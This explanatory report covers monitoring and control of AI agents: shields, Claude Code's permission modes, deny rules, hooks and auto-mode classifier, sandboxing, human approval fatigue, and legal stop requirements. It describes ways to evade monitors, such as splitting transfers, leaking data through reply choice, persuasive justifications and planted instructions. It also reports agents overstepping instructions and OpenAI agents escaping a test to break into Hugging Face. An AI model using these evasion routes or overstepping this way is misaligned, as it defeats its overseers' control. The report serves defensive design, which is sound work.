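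The proof uses a small example. A robot is sent at random, with equal probability, into the left or the right corridor. In each corridor it can move carefully and stay safe, or move recklessly and crash. The limit allows a crash in at most half of all runs, so a robot that is reckless in only one corridor respects it, while a robot that is reckless in both always crashes. When a robot tries a reckless move in the left corridor, the shield can't determine whether that robot respects the limit, because that depends on what it would have done in the right corridor. A shield that blocks the move would also block it for a robot that respects the limit, but a shield that permits reckless moves in both corridors fails to enforce the limit.

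The shield therefore has to make assumptions about what it can't see. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as badly as possible elsewhere, and in experiments by Heck and colleagues it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in those experiments, but it guarantees less. A third approach commits to permitting recklessness in one corridor and always blocking it in the other. Heck and colleagues built shields of this kind step by step from records of agents' behaviour. These shields keep the risk within the limit and permit significantly more than the pessimistic shield, but may need very large records.

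Shields can also constrain language-model agents. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a written manual, such as a company's travel rules, into a shield for an agent's tool calls. Under its example rules, the agent must check a route's distance before booking it and must not book flights of less than 500 km. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

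Without the shield, agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class, or never booked anything. Blocking bad calls wasn't enough because agents kept repeating them, so the shield also suggests a permitted next step. The shield allows a call only if the agent could still finish the task within the rules afterwards, which is the nonblocking requirement applied to one call at a time. In tests covering eight kinds of work, small open-weight models with the shield followed the rules better than proprietary models without it.

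The shield depends on an accurate translation of the manual into formal rules. One language model writes the rules, a second writes test cases from the manual, and the two revise their work until they agree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules are complete. If both models overlook the same sentence in the manual, the shield will not enforce it.

### Harms that get past a veto

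A veto can't make an agent do something it has failed to do. In Schneider's example, a seller takes a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. If an agent watching a vaccine freezer fails to report that the freezer is warming up, there is no action to block. A five-minute reporting deadline would let a monitor detect the failure, but the monitor would then have to raise the alarm itself, which is an override and requires information about whom to call.

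MENTOR prevents one kind of omission, quitting early, by making it an action that the shield can block. The agent has to call "done" to end its task, and the shield blocks that call while a booking is outstanding. The agent can still stall. The block must apply only to the agent's own call, because a person who wants to shut the agent down shouldn't have to wait for the booking.

Some harms consist of steps that each look harmless. Reading a file is fine and so is sending a message, but doing both may leak the file. A monitor that checks each action separately will miss this. If it blocks any transfer above 100 dollars, an agent can still move 1,800 dollars out of the account in twenty transfers of 90. Ray considers a rule that limits the total sent to each recipient per day, which requires the monitor to remember earlier transfers. With a limit of 1,000 dollars, the monitor would block the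 twelfth transfer to the same recipient in a day, because it would bring the total to 1,080.

An agent that sends ten of the transfers to one recipient and ten to another stays within the limit and still moves 1,800 dollars. A limit on the account's daily total would catch that, but not the same transfers spread over two days. A monitor's memory of earlier steps helps only if somebody has foreseen how the steps might combine, and it has to cover every agent involved. If one agent reads the file and passes the contents to another, which sends them, two separate monitors may each fail to detect a problem.

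A monitor also can't prevent harm it doesn't observe. Schneider warned that the rule against sending after reading works only if "send" includes every way of getting a message out, some of which may be buried deep in the system. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked addresses the same problem.

Other leaks remain hidden even from a monitor that sees every action. Suppose an agent that has read a salary file answers a request for a meeting with "Tuesday" if the salary is high and "Wednesday" if it is low. The reply leaks information only because a different salary would have produced a different reply, and the monitor sees only the reply the agent sent. A rule against such leaks fails Schneider's first condition, since no single run shows whether anything leaked. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no replies after reading the file, but it then also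 blocks replies that leak nothing.

Even when the monitor has access to the harmful action itself, it may fail to detect the harm. A program can check the amount and recipient of a transfer exactly, but whether an email contains personal information depends on what the text means. To decide that, the monitor needs a judge, often another language model, which sometimes makes mistakes. Ray's proof that a monitor can enforce a safety property assumes that every such judgement is correct.

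## How do language-model agents keep prohibitions separate from permission modes?

Many coding agents split the monitor's work in two. Fixed rules handle the tool calls that a program can recognise exactly, and a second language model judges some of the others. Both kinds of check rely on the fact that a language model only produces text, so ordinary software has to do everything else. It usually works in a loop:

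1. The program sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as one that edits files and one that runs commands.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its inputs.
3. The program reads the call and carries it out.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and returns to the first step.

Nothing happens to the computer before the third step, so the program can refuse a call at that point regardless of what the model wrote. The model is the controller, and its choices take effect through the program. An instruction in the prompt, such as Summer Yue's request that OpenClaw confirm before acting, affects only the second step.

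According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions in the prompt or in a project's instruction file influence what the model tries to do, "but they don't change what Claude Code allows".

### Six modes and three kinds of rule

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six permission modes, which are Claude Code's operating regimes.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to most other calls |
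|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading, and often commands that a classifier approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and edits in the project folder | A classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the user has approved in advance | The program blocks them |
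| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | The user decides |

The classifier is a second language model that reviews proposed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. In a terminal, newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. The user can switch modes with a keystroke, but asking the model in chat to switch has no effect.

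Users and administrators can add rules to any mode. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes the program prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If one rule denies every command that begins with "aws" (Amazon's cloud tool) and another allows "aws s3 ls", which only lists stored data, the program still blocks the listing.

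Applying deny rules first lets a reader understand each one without looking at the allow rules. If a team has 5 deny rules and 40 allow rules, someone reviewing the prohibitions only has to read the 5 deny rules. If more specific rules took priority instead, the reviewer would have to compare 5 × 40 = 200 pairs to look for exceptions, and check again whenever a colleague added an allow rule.

The drawback is that a team cannot write "block all aws commands except this one" as a broad denial plus a narrow permission. It could drop the broad denial, allow the one command, and run the agent in don't-ask mode, which blocks any other call that would need approval. But the protection then depends on the mode, and all aws commands will run if someone starts the agent in bypass mode.

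Rules about files are slightly more flexible because a list of denials can include exceptions. For instance, it can block every file whose name ends in ".env" except "sample.env". An exception applies only to rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't loosen an administrator's rule.

A denial at any level of settings overrides a permission at any other level. A downloaded project's deny rules take effect immediately because they can only restrict the agent, but its allow rules take effect only after the user agrees to trust the project's folder. Similarly, a factory may let several people stop a machine but only one operate it.

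Claude Code also treats denials and permissions differently when a call has several parts. If the model joins several commands into one, a deny rule applies when any part matches, but the combined command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies. Similarly, a deny rule blocks access through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, if it covers either the link or its target, while an allow rule must cover both.

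### One command in two modes

Suppose the model proposes the command "git push origin main", which uploads changes to a shared copy of the code. Anthropic describes six steps that such a call goes through. The table shows what happens to the command when no rule mentions it.

| Step | Manual mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hooks, which are extra checks the user has installed | No objection | No objection |
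| 2. Deny rules | No match | No match |
| 3. Ask rules | No match | No match |
| 4. Permission mode | Passes the call on | Runs the command |
| 5. Allow rules | No match | Not reached |
| 6. The user | Decides | Not reached |

If the user adds a deny rule for commands that begin with "git push", the program blocks the command at step 2 in both modes. Deny rules are independent of the mode because the program checks them before the mode.

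Programmers who build applications with Anthropic's development kit can write a function that replaces the user at step 6. A safety check in that function never runs for calls that an earlier step has approved, and in bypass mode earlier steps approve nearly all calls. Anthropic advises putting such checks in a hook, which runs at step 1.

Bypass mode therefore leaves some checks in place. Anthropic confirms that deny rules still block calls in that mode and that explicit ask rules still prompt the user. Hooks can also block calls. Allow rules have no effect, since the mode already permits almost everything they could.

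Claude Code also asks before running a deletion command aimed at a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In bypass mode, if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes, the program fails closed by denying the command, and an unattended agent can go on with other work. But users can turn this prompt off for bypass mode when they launch the program, so it is weaker than a deny rule. The check can also miss some deletions.

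### Hooks and mods

A hook is a program or other automatic check that Claude Code runs at a set moment, such as just before each tool call. Anthropic gives the example of a script that blocks the forced deletion of folders. When the model proposes to delete a temporary folder this way:

1. Claude Code sees that the call is a deletion command and starts the script.
2. The script reads the full command and finds the options that force the deletion.
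3. The script returns "deny" with a reason.
4. Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model.

If the script finds nothing wrong, it returns no decision, and the call continues to the deny rules. A hook can also return "allow", which can spare the user a prompt. Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules even then, so a hook can add a prohibition but can't cancel one.

Hooks are less reliable than permission rules. Some hooks call an outside server, and these fail open if the server isn't connected, meaning that Claude Code reports an error and lets the tool call continue to the next step. If the server sends a reply that Claude Code can't read, Claude Code refuses the tool call. Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for any hard limit.

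Mods are extensions whose code runs inside Claude Code. They are more powerful than hooks and can give their own decision on a call after the hooks have run. By default, a mod cannot approve a call that a deny rule blocks if an administrator manages the computer's Claude Code settings or the user has signed in to the session through a Team or Enterprise plan, though the organisation can change this. In any other set-up, a mod can approve such a call, as well as one that a hook has blocked.

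On a personal computer, deny rules apply in every permission mode, but some extensions can bypass them. By Anderson's reasoning, such an extension is part of the security apparatus, and a user who installs one trusts it as much as Claude Code itself.

The agent could also weaken its own restrictions if it could freely edit mods or settings. Claude Code therefore protects the folders that hold them, and in most modes the agent can't change those folders unless a person or the classifier approves. Bypass mode removes this protection, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the host computer.

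### The auto-mode classifier

In auto mode, the program applies the rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project folder, with a few exceptions, and sends most other calls to the classifier. When it enters this mode, the program suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrower allow rules and all deny rules remain in force.

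The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so it has to judge the action from what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent can produce persuasive justifications, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", that might mislead the classifier if it received them.

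Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier, since web pages and files may contain text planted by an attacker. If a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads that instruction, so it can't be directly influenced by it. It receives only the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones, but doesn't block anything.

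Withholding the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier also hides useful evidence. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic tested a version that also received the explanations and results, but it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

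Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the Claude Code program itself checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same input before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

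The program blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can clear an action that the first flagged but can't catch one that the first missed. Unlike the warehouse robot's second contactor, the second stage reduces needless blocks but lets through a few more dangerous actions.

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, called a subagent, the classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts. The assignment appears in the subagent's conversation where a user's message would, so a later check might treat it as authorised by the user. The classifier also reviews the subagent's individual actions and its final report. If it finds a problem with the report, the first agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

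In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the classifier's review. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. If the user switches modes while a check is running, Claude Code discards the verdict if it would not have requested one in the new mode. It then asks the user instead, or denies the action in don't-ask mode. This prevents an approval given under one mode's rules from taking effect under another's.

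When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues, and the model receives the classifier's reason with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the program asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves an action.

The second limit catches an agent that keeps overstepping between acceptable actions. If every other action it submits for review is blocked, starting with the first, it never gets three blocks in a row, but it reaches twenty blocks on its 39th action.

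If an unattended run has no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude Code keeps the session open and the agent continues working. Anyone who wants repeated blocks to stop an unattended agent has to set that up separately.

### Hard denies are not deny rules

The classifier follows its own rules, which people write in ordinary language. Anthropic ranks them in four tiers:

1. A hard deny blocks an action even if the user has asked for it. The built-in example covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems.
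2. A soft deny blocks a destructive action, such as overwriting the shared history of a project, unless one of the next two tiers applies.
3. An exception lifts a soft deny for a routine action.
4. The user's explicit request lifts a remaining soft deny if it describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

A hard deny is weaker than a deny rule. The classifier applies hard denies, so they have no effect in modes where it doesn't run. Anthropic describes them as actions the classifier should never approve, and says that anyone who wants to run one must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Deny rules work in every mode, and the program checks them before it runs the classifier.

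| Control | What applies it | In auto mode | In bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | The program, by matching the call | Blocks | Blocks |
| Ask rule | The program, by matching the call | Prompts the user | Prompts the user |
| Hard deny | The classifier, by judging the action | Blocks | No effect |
| Soft deny | The classifier, by judging the action | Blocks, unless an exception or explicit request applies | No effect |

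A hard deny concerns what an action would do, so it can cover commands nobody thought to list. A deny rule covers only calls that match its pattern, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. An organisation with an absolute prohibition can use both.

The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check and keeps no separate record of these limits. Anthropic warns that context compaction can remove such a limit, as Yue said happened to hers. Compaction can't remove a deny rule, because Claude Code keeps it outside the conversation.

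### Cedar and Qwen Code

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, uses the same precedence and can control access in many kinds of software. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids a set of requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. The order of the policies does not matter. If no policy matches, Cedar denies the request, whereas in Claude Code the current permission mode determines how an unmatched call is handled.

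Amazon's engineers described Cedar's decision procedure in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that a matching forbid policy always overrides a permit. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, so the engineers check that it agrees with the Lean version on many random inputs.

The proof doesn't ensure that a policy matches the requests its author had in mind, and it doesn't prevent evaluation errors. Cedar skips any policy it can't evaluate, such as one that refers to missing information. Skipping a permit policy can't let through any extra requests, but skipping a forbid policy can let through a request that the policy would have blocked. Cedar's validator can catch most such errors before a policy goes into use.

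*Control Tool Calls*, from the security company Keycard, shows how to combine Cedar with Claude Code. Keycard supplies a hook that checks every tool call against the customer's Cedar policies. A policy can let a call run silently or require a person's approval first, and the hook denies anything the policies don't permit. Because the check runs as a hook, its approval can't override Claude Code's own deny rules.

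Other coding agents have similar arrangements. *Auto Mode*, a page in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen Code, describes a mode with its own two-stage classifier. According to *Auto Mode*, deny rules block an action before it reaches the classifier, ask rules still require manual confirmation, and the program sets aside overly broad allow rules. Mistral AI's Vibe has permissions for individual tools in addition to its modes.

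### Checks at the point of execution

In all these agents, the program that checks a call also starts it. Two designs from 2026 add checks closer to where an action takes effect.

In Faramesh, tools are supposed to act only on a signed permit. The system first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that trivial differences don't matter. In one example, three differently written requests to send the same email produce the same hash. A policy check then denies the action, defers it to a person, or permits it and issues a permit for its hash.

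The permit expires, and it can't authorise a different action. It also names the version of the policy behind the decision, so it stops working if the policy changes before the action runs. In tests by Fatmi, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit failed. In 200 trials in which the check timed out or someone had triggered a kill switch, the system denied or deferred the action every time. Faramesh does not assess whether an action is wise, so it won't stop a permitted email that contains a foolish message.

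Tallam spreads enforcement more widely. One component decides whether an action may go ahead, and separate controls on the network, user identities, devices and data carry out the decision. The action proceeds only if every control that applies to it confirms its part. The deciding component can step in at seven points, starting when the agent forms a plan. It can also do more than allow or deny an action:

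- pause it
- escalate it to a person
- narrow the agent's powers
- modify the action
- defer it until some condition holds
- roll back something the agent has already done

Several of these are overrides. To modify a payment, for example, the system has to know the right amount.

Tallam argues that existing policy languages such as Cedar are too limited for agents because they judge each request independently. These languages have no built-in way to enforce a rule like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. Tallam's design keeps a record of the session so that it can enforce such rules.

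It also tracks who delegated to whom, and an agent has only the powers that everyone in the chain holds. If an employee may read and send files but the agent she instructs may only read them, any later agent in the chain can at most read them. Tallam tested the component that makes the decisions, but not the complete system with a working agent.

### Why rules about commands need operating-system isolation

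Faramesh's standard form suits a tool with a few well-defined inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email. It is much less useful for a tool that runs commands, because a command only starts a program, and what the program does next depends on its code and data. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no method can always determine a program's behaviour from its code.

A rule that matches the text of a command therefore doesn't limit what a program can do. Anthropic says such a deny rule covers the form of command the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". In Anderson's terms, Claude Code checks every tool call, but it doesn't invoke its rules again for each file the resulting program opens.

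The operating system is in a better position to check, because programs need it to open files and make network connections. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, the limits also apply to every program that a command starts. The operating system blocks any attempt to write to a folder outside the limits, regardless of the command's text.

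Isolation also works regardless of why the agent misbehaves. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's point that if passwords and other credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the agent misbehaves because of a user's mistake, because of an attacker or because the model has found an unexpected route.

The sandbox can't replace the rules, because it covers only commands. A tool that sends email through an outside service, for example, doesn't run inside it. The sandbox also allows harmful changes as well as useful ones within the folders it leaves open, so a sandboxed command can still delete the whole project.

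Claude Code's sandbox partly depends on the permission mode by default. Claude Code may retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry can go ahead without a prompt. A strict setting turns these retries off.

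## Who or what should decide when to stop an agent?

In Claude Code, a deny rule, the auto-mode classifier and the user can each veto a command. They make different mistakes, so a designer has to decide which of them should judge which actions. Authority matters too, because the person who notices an agent doing harm may not work for the company that can switch it off.

### What each does best

A fixed rule applies in the same way to every call. It takes almost no computation to apply, no one can get an exception by arguing for it, and anyone can look up in advance what the rule blocks. It suits actions that a program can recognise and that nobody should ever approve, such as deleting a company's customer database.

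But people write the rules, often to get rid of prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

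A person can object for a reason that nobody wrote down, and the user is the best judge of what she asked for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent set out to delete the shared copies. Only the user knew whether she meant those too or just the copies on her own computer.

A trained classifier can block a dangerous command that no rule mentions, and it doesn't get tired or bored. It takes up the user's time only when it blocks something. However, it has to infer what the user wanted, and it is sometimes wrong.

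### Testers against the classifier

Anthropic compared people with its classifier in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

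The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both blocked, only one blocked, and neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
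| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. If their mistakes were independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

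Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The study probably somewhat understates how well people review commands. The testers had little to lose, whereas a developer working on her own company's systems may check a strange command more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the people or the classifier blocked, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic built the classifier and had a commercial interest in the result. Still, these objections can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

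Anthropic's data from real use point the same way, though less conclusively. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

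### When to ask a person

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests for permission after receiving many of them. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, but the testers' results suggest that many users approve by reflex. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

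Some of the difference comes from what people are shown. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

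A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent has done much, so the user can compare it with what she wanted without knowing what each command does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that sometimes did more than the practitioners had asked, without breaking any permission rule. A user can notice this in a plan, but rarely in a prompt about one command.

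The 39 per cent figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones, since many of the rejected plans may have been safe and just not what the user had in mind. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, for instance after opening a web page that contains an attacker's instructions. The individual steps therefore still need to be checked, and a rule or classifier is better suited than a person to doing that hundreds of times a day.

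Asking a user for approval too often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from experiments on people. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day, and the user blocks 17 per cent of those she sees in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent of those she sees later.

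| | Asks about the 20 most suspicious actions | Asks about 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions shown to the user | 6 | 10, spread evenly |
| Dangerous actions she blocks, on average | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Reducing the number of approval prompts helps, but Anthropic's testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The prompts also need to make problems easier to notice.

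*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing plans, marking irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent partway through a task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents allow a person to override a proposed action by correcting its details before it runs. The Consensus also cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A system that relies on approvals therefore has to limit how many requests an agent can make.

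Employers can ease or worsen reviewers' fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, scheduling reviews when people are alert, and checking for careless approvals. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Software that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse by treating a tired user's clicks as a preference and giving the agent more freedom.

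### How often the classifier is wrong

In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

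In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. A user who was paying attention would be the best judge of what she had approved.

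Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The classifier catches 83 per cent of the 10, or about 8, and blocks 0.4 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 40. Only about one block in six is justified. The table also gives results for the classifier's quick first stage alone, which blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the overreaching ones.

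| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9 | 1 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8 | 2 | 40 |

The second stage avoids about 800 needless blocks but misses one more dangerous action. Forty needless blocks are tolerable because a block doesn't end the session; if it did, users would soon turn the classifier off.

The share of blocks that are false alarms depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions, as well as on the classifier. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same classifier would catch 83 and still block about 40 harmless ones, so two thirds of its blocks would be justified.

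The classifier could also be used to select which actions a person reviews. A user who reviewed only the blocked actions would get 48 requests instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. She would have more reason to read each one carefully, and she could correct the classifier when it blocked something she wanted. But she would never see the two dangerous actions it missed, so she should still check anything that could do severe damage.

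Anthropic gives similar advice. It describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully examine every action. In August 2026, after further work on the classifier, Anthropic still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some of that work was with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples.

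### Who could have stopped past incidents

Classifiers and permission prompts help only if somebody has installed them and is entitled to use them. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) examined how often anyone stopped an AI system that was causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses that includes Summer Yue's account of OpenClaw.

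Perez started with 1,480 incidents and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. They first excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the rest, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez resolved disagreements with a procedure he had fixed in advance and judged the hard cases himself.

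Of the 1,213 incidents that remained, 972, or about 80 per cent, involved no stop. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

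The database can't show how often stops work in general. Successful technical stops are probably missing, because nobody is likely to report a cut-off that quietly prevents harm. The count also depends on what is considered a stop. Perez includes Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe crash had killed Elaine Herzberg, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots a few days after one ran into a child.

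Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez counted 340 in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. Even a stop that anyone may use can go unused. He gives the example of a man who fell and became caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died.

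In the remaining 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. Perez called the gap legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and technical if the technology did not yet exist. Courts in the United States, for example, continued to use the COMPAS program to predict reoffending after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was set up to do so. By contrast, a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white lorry in 2016 had no means of recognising the danger in time.

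| | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **All 632 incidents** | **506** | **126** | **80%** |

The pattern also reverses for autonomous systems. The gap was legal in 87 per cent of cases involving tools that only produced an output, but in only 14 per cent of cases involving agents, which acted over several steps with little supervision. The agent figure comes from 35 incidents. Thirty of these had technical gaps, of which 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents, so they are weak evidence about coding agents.

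The overall finding that most gaps were legal depends partly on Perez's decision to count harm from AI-generated content that spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He acknowledges that no reliable way exists to screen such content in advance, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical. The two models' answers about whether a stop had been possible also matched in only about 60 per cent of incidents. When Perez rechecked 24 harder cases where the answers had matched, he changed five. The finding that 80 per cent of incidents had no stop is firmer, because the models' answers matched more often on what had happened than on what could have happened.

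Agents were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for simpler tools. Perez found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected. In most of the others, the obstacle was that nobody had the means or the authority to stop the system, or that those who had them did not use them.

Someone other than the agent's operator may also be the first to notice a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, without knowing whose agents they were.

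### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that specifically require a way to stop AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Suppliers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

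That requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

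Machinery will be regulated separately. The European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and these must reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 14. Until then, machinery law still requires a warehouse robot to have an emergency stop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the power to stop a system to the people who oversee it at the organisation using it. Perez points out that no public authority may stop a system this way. Authorities can restrict a dangerous system or have it withdrawn from the market, but this takes longer. The act also does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

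Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make stopping possible. Three of the seven apply to a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The Vietnamese law, the most complete of the three, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and allows government agencies to order a suspension.

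The other four deal with services or their use. A Californian law, for example, requires a company that licenses out an AI system to revoke the licence if the customer removes the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The system can continue to run everywhere else.

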